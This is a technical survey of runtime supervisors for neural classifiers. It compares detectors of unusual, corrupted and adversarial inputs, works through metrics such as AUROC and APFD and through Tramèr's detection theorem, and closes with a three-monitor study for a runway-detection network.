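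The standard collections may also be easier to detect than they seem. Kozyra and Reinert enlarged all of them to ImageNet's resolution, which makes a 32-by-32-pixel image of a house number very blurry. A detector could respond to the blur instead of the unfamiliar content.

None of the detectors was good at separating corrupted CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones. Their average AUROCs were all between 0.54 and 0.63, but the results differed greatly between corruptions. ODIN, which makes a small change to the input and then computes a modified softmax score, had an AUROC of 0.80 on images with changed contrast and 0.44 on images with Gaussian noise.

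For ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert added an extended version of TASTE, because a score based only on the predicted class can miss changes in the other 999. The extended version computes a response for every class and adds up the highest and lowest 5%. This raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77 on attacks and from 0.68 to 0.85 on standard OOD data. The extended version had the highest overall average, 0.80, followed by the Mahalanobis detector at 0.76.

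That ranking depends on the mix of tests. The overall average for ImageNet includes ten adversarial sets but only five standard OOD sets. If the two categories had the opposite weights, the Mahalanobis detector would lead with 0.84 against 0.82. The extended version of TASTE had the lowest false positive rate of any detector on attacked ImageNet photographs, but that rate was still 57% at a true positive rate of 95%, so it would be hard to use against attacks in practice.

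### Ranking a classifier's errors first

The AUROCs so far compare hard inputs with nominal ones, whether or not the classifier got them right. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well a score ranks the classifier's actual errors. This matters to a developer who has many unlabelled test inputs, can have people label only some of them, and wants to find as many errors as possible early on.

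The usual measure for this task is the *average percentage of fault detection* (APFD). With N inputs, M of which are errors, it is

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M) / (N · M) + 1 / (2N),

where TF_i is the position of the i-th error in the ranking. Suppose that 2 of 10 inputs are errors and that they come first and fourth. The APFD is then 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. If they came first and second, it would be 0.90, the best possible value. A random order gives 0.5 on average.

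The best possible value depends on how common errors are. If e is the proportion of errors, no ranking can score above 1 − e/2. The APFD can be converted into the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers:

AUROC = (APFD − e/2) / (1 − e).

In the example, this gives (0.80 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.875. APFD values from test sets with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, combines a score for ambiguity with one for atypicality. Both use the features from the layer before the output. For each class, DuFP finds the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training input of that class, and converts this into an estimate of how densely the class fills that area. The developer sets k in proportion to the size of the class. The two scores are

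ambiguity = P(strongest rival class) / P(predicted class),

atypicality = 1 / (density of the predicted class),

where the probabilities P come from the densities and from how common each class is in the training data. Ambiguity is high when a rival class has as much support nearby as the predicted one. Atypicality is high when the predicted class has hardly any training inputs nearby, even if every other class has fewer still.

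DuFP takes the logarithm of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the whole test set, and adds them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An input between two classes with rescaled scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.78. An input far from all the training data, with scores of 0.2 and 1, gets 0.36, which is still higher than the 0.20 for an ordinary input with scores of 0.2 and 0.2. The rescaling needs all the test inputs at once, so a developer would have to fix the scale in advance to use DuFP as a supervisor at run time.

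The researchers compared DuFP with more than 20 other methods on four image datasets and two text datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes. AG News contains news articles, and DBpedia contains descriptions from Wikipedia. Half the inputs in each adversarial set were attacked and half were unaltered. The table gives the APFD of softmax confidence first and DuFP second.

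| Dataset | Nominal | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 / 0.875 | 0.548 / 0.559 | 0.516 / 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.771 / 0.788 | 0.700 / 0.725 | 0.496 / 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.887 / 0.909 | 0.878 / 0.900 | 0.503 / 0.658 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.869 / 0.874 | 0.861 / 0.866 | 0.844 / 0.851 |
| AG News | 0.851 / 0.863 | 0.732 / 0.748 | 0.758 / 0.765 |
| DBpedia | 0.907 / 0.956 | 0.807 / 0.818 | 0.827 / 0.847 |

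DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. On ordinary images its lead over softmax confidence is small, because softmax confidence already finds most errors there. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 19.7% of the ordinary images wrong, so softmax confidence's APFD of 0.771 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84. The low APFD values for corrupted Fashion-MNIST are hard to interpret, because even a perfect ranking would score only a little above 0.5 if the classifier got most of those images wrong.

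DuFP's advantage is largest on attacked images from Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where softmax confidence is close to random. If every attack on the SVHN classifier succeeded, about 52% of the mixed set would be errors, and a perfect ranking would score only 0.74. Under the same assumption, the AUROC would be about 0.51 for softmax confidence and 0.83 for DuFP.

On ImageNet-100, unlike the other image datasets, softmax confidence does almost as well on the adversarial set as on ordinary images. This is probably because many of the errors in the adversarial set were ordinary ones, which softmax confidence is good at finding. Under the APFD formula, a score of 0.851 is possible only if the classifier got at most 30% of the inputs wrong. It got 11.2% of ordinary images wrong, so the unaltered half of the set accounts for about 6 of these 30 percentage points. That leaves at most 24 points for the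 attacked half, so fewer than half of the attacked images can have fooled the classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence that softmax confidence can detect successful attacks on larger images.

Softmax confidence also performs well on the two text datasets. This fits how the attacks work, since TextFooler and PWWS stop replacing words as soon as the class changes, which tends to leave the sentence near the decision boundary.

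### Why surprise scores did badly at ranking errors

Li and colleagues also tested LSA, DSA and MDSA, the scores that did very well on unfamiliar images in Weiss and colleagues' experiment. In Li and colleagues' study, these scores were barely better than a random order. Their version of MDSA had APFDs between 0.50 and 0.61.

The main reason is probably how the study used the scores. Weiss and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise score. Li and colleagues followed earlier work and first converted the scores into *coverage*, which divides the range of scores into intervals and counts how many contain at least one test input. Suppose three inputs have surprise scores of 9.5, 9.4 and 0.3, and each interval is 1 wide. Ranking by score puts the 9.4 second, but ranking by added coverage puts the 0.3 second because the 9.4 falls into an interval that the 9.5 already covers. Once every interval contains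 an input, ranking by added coverage no longer puts surprising inputs ahead of ordinary ones.

This makes the poor results weak evidence against surprise scores as supervisors. DuFP's atypicality score is very similar to LSA, since both measure how sparse the predicted class's training features are around the input, and it improved the ranking when used directly. When Li and colleagues varied the weights, the best results usually came from combining atypicality with ambiguity and giving ambiguity most of the weight. But for ImageNet-100, the best weight for atypicality was only 0.01. They attribute this to the large number of classes and the few training images in each, which make the density estimates less reliable.

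NAC-CTM, another coverage method, ranks inputs by how many of the network's neurons they activate. It had the best APFD of all the methods on attacked SVHN images, at 0.694, but did far worse than random on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images, at 0.319.

DuFP's combination took 11 to 35 seconds on each of the three smaller image datasets, about 5 minutes on ImageNet-100 and 19 minutes on DBpedia. Softmax confidence took less than a tenth of a second on each dataset. Much of DuFP's time goes into extracting features from the training data, which a developer has to do only once.

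### Training one detector on examples of every fault

DuFP combines two scores by a fixed rule and uses no examples of attacks. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard train a detector to learn the rule from labelled examples of faulty inputs. Their detector is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which flags an image if a weighted sum of the SVM's inputs is above a threshold. For CIFAR-10, these inputs are 2,048 features from the classifier's last hidden layer and the 10 softmax probabilities sorted from highest to lowest.

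The faulty inputs were images from other datasets, plus ordinary, corrupted and adversarial images that the classifier got wrong. The researchers compared these with ordinary images that it got right. With all four kinds of faulty input together, the AUROC was 0.97 on CIFAR-10, 0.93 on Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images) and 0.94 on ImageNet. Softmax confidence scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.88 respectively.

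The gain was much larger on confident errors. Gorbett and Blanchard selected faulty CIFAR-10 inputs, excluding PGD images, on which the classifier's confidence was above 99.999%. Softmax confidence was almost useless on these, with an AUROC of 0.51, while the SVM reached 0.92. The hidden features evidently contain information about errors that is lost in the softmax probabilities.

These results seem to contradict Weiss and colleagues' conclusion that developers need several supervisors, but the SVM had a large advantage because it was trained on examples of the same faults it later had to detect, including images from the same attacks with the same settings. Gorbett and Blanchard also trained SVMs to tell the kinds of faulty input apart, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00. The features therefore differ between kinds, and a detector trained on all of the kinds can learn to recognise each one.

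To measure this advantage, they left one kind of input at a time out of the training data and tested the SVM on it. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.99 for house numbers, 0.95 for corrupted images, and 0.82 for FGSM images. Softmax confidence does about as well on FGSM images without any training examples.

PGD images were an exception even when the SVM had trained on them. The combined detector missed them, and the researchers recommend using a separate detector for these images. The classifier's average confidence was nearly 100% on PGD images, compared with 80% on correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The other faulty inputs had lower confidence, so no single weight on confidence suits both kinds.

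This also casts doubt on one of the softmax results. The paper gives softmax confidence an AUROC of 0.99 or more on PGD images. A supervisor that flags low confidence cannot reach that score if the attacked images have the highest confidence, so the calculation seems to have flagged high confidence instead. An ordinary softmax supervisor would then have an AUROC close to zero on the same images, in line with the 0.06 that Kozyra and Reinert measured on one of their PGD sets.

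The Carlini-Wagner results are easier to interpret because Gorbett and Blanchard set κ to 0, so the attack was not optimized to make the classifier confident in the wrong answer. Softmax confidence detected the L2 version with an AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on ImageNet. This supports the prediction that softmax confidence catches attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Weiss and colleagues could not test this separately because they averaged over four attacks.

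### Where the results depart from the predictions

The ensembles' mutual information had an AUROC of 0.84 on ambiguous digits, although it should not respond to ambiguity if every network divides the probability in the same way. This can happen because real networks never agree exactly and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If one network gives an ambiguous digit probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and another gives it 0.45 and 0.55, their mutual information is only 0.005. If they give a clear digit probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and of 0.998 and 0.002, it is less than 0.0001, so the ambiguous digit ranks as more suspicious. On Fashion-MNIST the AUROC was only 0.57, perhaps because the networks also disagree about many ordinary pictures of clothing.

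Ensembles were also unexpectedly poor at detecting digits among clothing images. The predictive entropy of 20 networks had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the entropy of a single network. Weiss and colleagues suspect feature collapse, which would make the networks agree confidently on an image that none of them has learned to handle. But feature collapse does not explain why mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout did much better, with an AUROC of 0.86.

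Supervisors based on distances between features gave the least consistent results on attacks. MDSA had an AUROC of 0.94 on digits and 0.86 on clothing, while the similar Mahalanobis detector had only 0.58 on CIFAR-10. The size of the perturbations may partly explain the difference. Attacks on MNIST often have a limit of about 0.25, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and a larger perturbation can leave a clearer trace in the features. The detectors also differ, and the classifiers were trained differently, so these studies don't show how much each factor contributes.

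Given how the supervisors work, their results should differ by type of image corruption. An autoencoder should give noisy images high anomaly scores and blurred images low ones. Weiss and colleagues' averages of 0.84 and 0.77 combine all the corruptions in each collection, so the autoencoder could have missed every blurred image and still scored well. Testing this would require a separate AUROC for each type of corruption.

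## What does a good score on adversarial inputs show?

A supervisor can catch nearly every image from one attack and almost none from another, even if both attacks target the same classifier. This is mainly because some attacks leave the classifier more confident in its wrong answer than others do.

### Attack strength and confidence

The linear classifier with 784 pixels and weights of 0.05 or −0.05 gives a certain image a score of 2. If that score is the difference between the two classes' logits, the softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Changing every pixel by 0.051 in the most damaging direction lowers the score by 2, and larger changes lower it in proportion:

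| Change per pixel | Score | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Right | 88% |
| 0.051 | 0 | Tied | 50% |
| 0.102 | −2 | Wrong | 88% |
| 0.153 | −4 | Wrong | 98% |

The smallest change that flips the model's answer brings its confidence down to 50%, the lowest value possible with two classes, so a softmax supervisor easily flags the altered image. Doubling the change gives a wrong answer with exactly the same confidence as the original, so the supervisor cannot tell the two images apart. Tripling it makes the altered image look less suspicious than the original.

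The AUROC can therefore take any value. Suppose three ordinary images have scores of 1, 2 and 3. An attack that stops just past the boundary leaves all three with a score of almost 0, and softmax confidence separates them perfectly from the originals, with an AUROC of 1. An attack that fills a budget lowers all three scores by the same amount:

| Change per pixel | Scores after the attack | AUROC |
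|---|---|---|
| 0.089 | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.115 | −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.166 | −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 | 0 |

All of these attacks fool the classifier on every image. Only their strength differs.

Weiss and colleagues point out this weakness of softmax scores, and their own averages may obscure it. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 on Fashion-MNIST images altered by four attacks. Only one of these attacks, DeepFool, stops at the decision boundary. If softmax confidence had a perfect AUROC of 1 on DeepFool images and the attacks had equal weight, its average on the other three was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

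### Results by attack and budget

The table gives Kozyra and Reinert's AUROC results for three detectors on each of their ten sets of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attack budgets are L-infinity limits except in the last two rows.

| Attack | Budget | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4/255 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
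| PGD | 4/255 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Softmax confidence becomes a worse supervisor as the PGD or AutoAttack budget grows, as in the linear example. Doubling the FGSM budget has little effect, probably because FGSM takes a single step and a longer step does not reliably make a neural network more confident in the wrong class.

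TASTE scores higher as the budget of PGD and AutoAttack increases, so a paper that used only three sets could have found either TASTE or softmax confidence better, depending on which sets it chose. On the two FGSM sets and the weakest PGD set, softmax confidence averages 0.61 and TASTE 0.47. On the three sets with either an L-infinity budget of 8/255 from PGD or AutoAttack or an L2 budget of 1.0, softmax confidence averages 0.12 and TASTE 0.83.

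*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found the same decline. Against PGD, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255, 0.11 at 4/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. A score that measures how consistently the classifier answers when the input changes slightly did much better but also declined, from 0.83 to 0.73. With the same attack and a budget of 2/255, softmax confidence scored 0.58 in Kozyra and Reinert's test, so the classifier and the attack's other settings also affect the result.

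*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) also shows the contrast between minimal and stronger attacks. On an ImageNet classifier, four detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.63 on DeepFool images and at most 0.002 on PGD images. Reversing the scores would catch nearly all the PGD images but do worse than chance on DeepFool images, and the false alarms would be the ordinary images that originally scored as most normal.

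### Do adversarial images fool other classifiers?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how often images made to fool one classifier also fool others. They altered 1,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and tested the altered images on other networks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. GRA is one of many attacks designed to produce images that transfer. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

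| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

BIM fools ResNet-50 almost every time but transfers worse than the much weaker FGSM. Suppose a developer tests a supervisor on the 1,000 BIM images and later replaces ResNet-50 with ViT. ViT misclassifies only 75 of the images. The other 925 are slightly noisy photographs that it classifies correctly, but each one the supervisor accepted would still count as a miss in the old test.

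The developer therefore has to run the attack again on the new classifier. This produces different images, so a change in the supervisor's AUROC may come from the images rather than the supervisor. A set of corrupted images avoids this problem because it stays the same when the classifier changes.

An adversarial set can remain useful after a network is retrained. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. They searched for patterns of changes, each of which would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. The patterns worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. This is limited evidence about ordinary test sets, because most attacks compute a separate change for each image, and the limits on the size of the changes here,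 from 0.25 to 1.0, were far above the usual 0.031.

Transfer can also be high between different networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that most untargeted attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on networks other than the one attacked. For PGD, the rate ranged from 75% on AlexNet to 92% on a large RegNet. These figures are far above those for BIM in the table, so a developer has to measure the transfer rate instead of assuming a typical one.

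Even if every image still fools the new classifier, the supervisor's scores may change. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that compute the same outputs from different internal features. For example, one network might double a feature and halve its weight in the last layer. An image that fools one network always fools the other, and softmax confidence is identical. A nearest-neighbour score can differ, because doubling one feature changes which training images are closest. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because it measures each feature relative to its usual spread, which also doubles.

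### Tramèr's theorem

A supervisor that does well against attacks that ignore it may still fail against attackers who take it into account. Claiming that it resists those attackers means claiming that it handles *every* altered image within the budget. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this is nearly as hard as classifying the altered images correctly.

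In the theorem, a *detector* is a classifier together with its supervisor. It either outputs a class or rejects the input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x itself and classifies it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. By the theorem, a detector robust at distance ε on, say, 90% of images can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least 90% of images.

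If the detector accepts an input x̂, the new classifier outputs the detector's class. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the class of that image. If there is no such image, it guesses.

The proof starts with an image x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and an altered version x̂ at most ε/2 from x.

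1. If the detector accepts x̂, its class is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x. The image is therefore at most ε from x, and since the detector accepts it, its class is correct.

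A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original image is at 0 and shows a 4. The detector outputs 4 for inputs up to 3, rejects those between 3 and 7, and outputs 9 from 7 onwards. It is robust at distance 6, so the new classifier searches up to 3 units in each direction. From an input at 3, the search covers 0 to 6 and can only find a 4, but from 5 it covers 2 to 8 and might find a 9.

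Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε. This detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different class. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong answer for an image x̂ within ε of the original. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is always right within ε/2 of the original, so it gives the halfway image a different class from x̂, and the detector rejects x̂.

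The converse construction rejects many ordinary images because it accepts an unaltered image only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If that figure is exact, a detector built from this network would be robust at 16/255 on 73.71% of images, but would reject or misclassify the other 26% even without an attack.

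### What the theorem implies for claims of strong detection

Both constructions are far too slow to use, because they require an exhaustive search through images with thousands of pixel values. The theorem is still useful for checking whether a claim about detection is plausible. For example, a detector robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 would have implied a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure in 2021 was about 79%.

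Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. An MNIST detector supposedly worked at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace one real digit with another.

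Tramèr attributes these implausible results mainly to the fact that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and then concluded that the detector would catch all attacks. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors. By contrast, two defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One is a CIFAR-10 detector with 37% guaranteed robust accuracy at 8/255, and the other is a classifier with 39% at 4/255.

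The theorem does not prove that any of the 12 claims is false. A slow classifier might be more robust than the fast ones that researchers can build. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the main obstacle to robustness seems to be a shortage of training data, not computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on all of their CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector and only uses extra computation when it classifies an image. Still, nobody has shown that this extra computation cannot help.

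The theorem also has no bearing on the narrower claim that a supervisor has an AUROC of, say, 0.94 on images from four named attacks. That claim can be accurate for those images.

### Guaranteed detection and false alarms

A supervisor can guarantee that it catches every attack within a budget if it accepts enough false alarms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the fact that a limited change to the input can only produce a limited change in the output. They define the margin q as the lead of the highest output over the second highest, and prove that a successful attack within distance ε satisfies

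q(x̂) ≤ cLε − q(x),

where L is the fastest rate at which the network's outputs can change and c is a constant that depends on the norm (√2 for L2).

In the linear example, cL is 39.2 for a change of up to ε per pixel. With ε = 0.1, an attack on the image with a score of 2 can produce a wrong answer with a margin of at most 3.92 − 2 = 1.92. The supervisor has no access to the original margin, which could have been as low as 0, so to be safe it has to flag every input with a margin below 3.92, including the unaltered image.

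Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design fixes the value of L. The supervisor caught every successful attack. It also flagged 10.5% of ordinary images when the L2 budget was 0.1, 58.5% when it was 0.5 and 95% when it was 1.0.

For an ordinary network, L is unknown, so they estimate it separately around each input. On a standard VGG-16, one version of their supervisor again caught every attack in the test, although the guarantee covered only 63% to 83% of them. Its false alarm rate rose from 15% with a budget of 0.05 to 93% with a budget of 0.5. By Tramèr's definition, a detector that rejects 93% of ordinary images can be robust on at most 7% of them, even if it catches every attack.

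Adversarial training reduces the problem by giving ordinary images larger margins. With a budget of 0.5, it lowered the false alarm rate of another version of the supervisor from 94% to 32%, while the detection rate stayed at 99% or more.

### What a test report has to state

A report needs to state which trained copy of the model was attacked and whether the supervisor monitored that copy or a different one. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a high detection rate is partly due to the attack transferring poorly.

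It also needs to give *the norm and the budget*. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' supervisor caught every successful attack on a vision transformer with 3.6% false alarms, but the L2 budget was 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, this budget changes each value by about a fifteenth of a brightness step on the 0–255 scale. Rounding the pixels to whole steps, as is done when saving most image files, would erase this change.

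Kozyra and Reinert's table of results by attack does not give the success rate, which is the share of altered images that caused errors. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. That is a poor result if every attack succeeded. But if only a quarter did, and softmax confidence could not tell the failures from ordinary images (an AUROC of 0.5), its AUROC on the successful quarter was 0.94. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their detection rate only from attacks that changed the classifier's answer.

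The report should also define a successful attack. In the transfer benchmark, Wang and colleagues count every altered image that a network misclassifies as a success, even if the network would have misclassified the original too. One adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of the images under both FGSM and BIM, so many of these were probably errors it would have made without the attack.

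Comparing the network's confidence in its wrong answers with its confidence on ordinary images shows whether the test was easy or hard for softmax scores. A report should show the spread of confidence as well as the average, because near ties and very confident errors can average to a moderate value.

An AUROC should come with the detection and false alarm rates at a stated threshold. Tramèr could not derive a useful limit on robust accuracy from an AUROC alone. Rates at one threshold do give a limit. Robust accuracy is at least 100% minus the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, provided the miss rate holds for the worst possible attack. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this gave 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier then known had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that distance.

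## Should a supervisor flag unusual inputs or wrong predictions?

A test of a supervisor needs a rule for which alarms count as correct, either those on unusual inputs or those on wrong predictions. The choice hardly matters for successful adversarial inputs, which are all both altered and misclassified, or for invalid inputs, where any class the classifier outputs is wrong. But classifiers still get many corrupted inputs right, and an alarm on one of those is correct only if the supervisor is meant to flag unusual inputs.

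Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 corrupted images right, and a supervisor flags 90% of both groups:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 765 | 85 |
| Wrong answers | 135 | 15 |

This supervisor detects 90% of the unusual inputs, but within the corrupted set its alarms don't help identify which answers are wrong. It rejects 900 of these images, discarding 765 right answers and stopping 135 errors. Rejecting 900 at random would also stop 135 errors on average.

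### The argument for counting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge supervisors by how well they detect the classifier's errors. They define a classifier's *model scope* as the set of inputs it gets right, and an ideal supervisor rejects exactly the inputs outside it. Two classifiers trained on the same data have different scopes, so they need different ideal supervisors, although the ideal OOD detector would be the same for both.

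One argument for flagging wrong predictions instead of unusual inputs is that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. Their classifier was 93.7% accurate on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. To test whether a supervisor flags OOD images, the tester has to choose the factor at which they become OOD, and that choice determines which alarms count as correct. Checking whether a prediction was wrong requires only the classifier's output and the image's label, which the tester already has.

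Even a perfect OOD detector would be a flawed supervisor. Guérin and colleagues simulated one that rejects every image from the unusual set and accepts every ordinary test image. They tested it in 54 cases, combining two networks and three ordinary datasets with nine unusual sets per dataset (three with new classes, three with corruptions and three with attacks). When the unusual images came from new classes, every prediction on them was wrong, so the detector never discarded a right answer. It still accepted every mistake on the ordinary images, and its median recall, the proportion of all errors that it stopped, was below 0.93. Recall was lower still for corruptions and attacks.

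For example, in a test with 1,000 original images and 1,000 at a brightness factor of 2, the classifier makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images. The perfect OOD detector rejects every brightened image, which stops 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also discards 804 correct answers.

Recall also depends on the proportion of unusual images, which is usually far higher in test sets than among the inputs a system receives in use. If 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the classifier gets 6.3% of the others wrong, it makes about 724 errors. The perfect detector stops 100 of them, or 14%.

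Judging supervisors by the errors they catch can also change which one looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six supervisors, including *Outside-the-Box*, which draws the smallest boxes that enclose the training features of each class and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but it did not have the same lead at detecting OOD images.

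They also found an easy improvement that follows from the definition, which is to leave out the training images the classifier gets wrong when fitting the supervisor. Developers usually fit it to all of them. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional map of the features many of these were far from the rest of their class. A single outlier can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple box supervisor from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in the proportion of its alarms raised on misclassified inputs. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 cases.

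Later work has adopted the error-based definition, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a supervisor's threshold. Guérin and colleagues still recommend adding unusual inputs to error-based tests, which often contain only ordinary images.

### The case for flagging unusual inputs anyway

A right answer on an unfamiliar input may be a lucky guess, and a supervisor that rejects a lucky guess has arguably done its job. The number of lucky guesses depends on the number of classes. Suppose the classifier in the first example recognises some of the 1,000 corrupted images and picks a class at random for the rest. With ten classes, an accuracy of 85% means it recognises about 833 images and guesses another 17 correctly. With two classes, it recognises 700 and guesses 150 correctly. So lucky guesses could account for up to 150 of the 765 discarded answers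 in a two-class problem, but only about 17 in a ten-class one.

A network can also be right by luck because it relies on an incidental feature, and its accuracy won't reveal this. For example, a network that associates feeders with hummingbirds will correctly identify hummingbirds at feeders but mislabel other birds there. To address this, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction, however confident the network is, if its internal representation lacks the meaningful features that the output normally relies on. The paper calls such inputs "out of model scope," but Guérin and colleagues define that term differently, counting every input that the network predicts correctly as in scope.

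Another reason to flag unusual inputs is caution. An error rate measured on foggy images applies to that fog and that classifier, and a deployed system will meet conditions that nobody tested. Dario and colleagues call it a "precautionary principle" to reject unusual images however well the model handles them. They accept that this discards many correct predictions because, they argue, such images are rare in practice. That argument would not hold where unusual images are common, such as at an airport with fog every other morning.

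### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested both approaches together on their runway-detection network, with three monitors in series:

1. The *position monitor* compares the aircraft's position and angles with the range for which engineers designed the system. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees.
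2. The *image monitor* measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The *model monitor* runs after the network. It draws boxes around the last-layer outputs of correct training detections, following Guérin and colleagues' advice to leave out the wrong ones, and rejects outputs that fall outside.

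The network was trained on synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or detected one that was not there.

The results use three measures, each a proportion of the whole test set: safety gain (errors that the monitors reject), residual hazard (errors that they accept) and availability cost (right answers that they reject). The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the percentage of rejected images that were errors.

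| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Position and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Image and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
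| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Using all three monitors roughly halved the hazard. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain of 0.097 is not far below the sum of their separate gains, 0.127. Together, the monitors stopped about 215 errors but also discarded about 688 right answers.

The combination looks weaker in the last column. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so rejecting images at random would also give 20.2% in that column. The position and image monitors barely exceed this, and only the model monitor is clearly better than chance at finding errors. All three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images, for a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting that many at random would have given 0.082.

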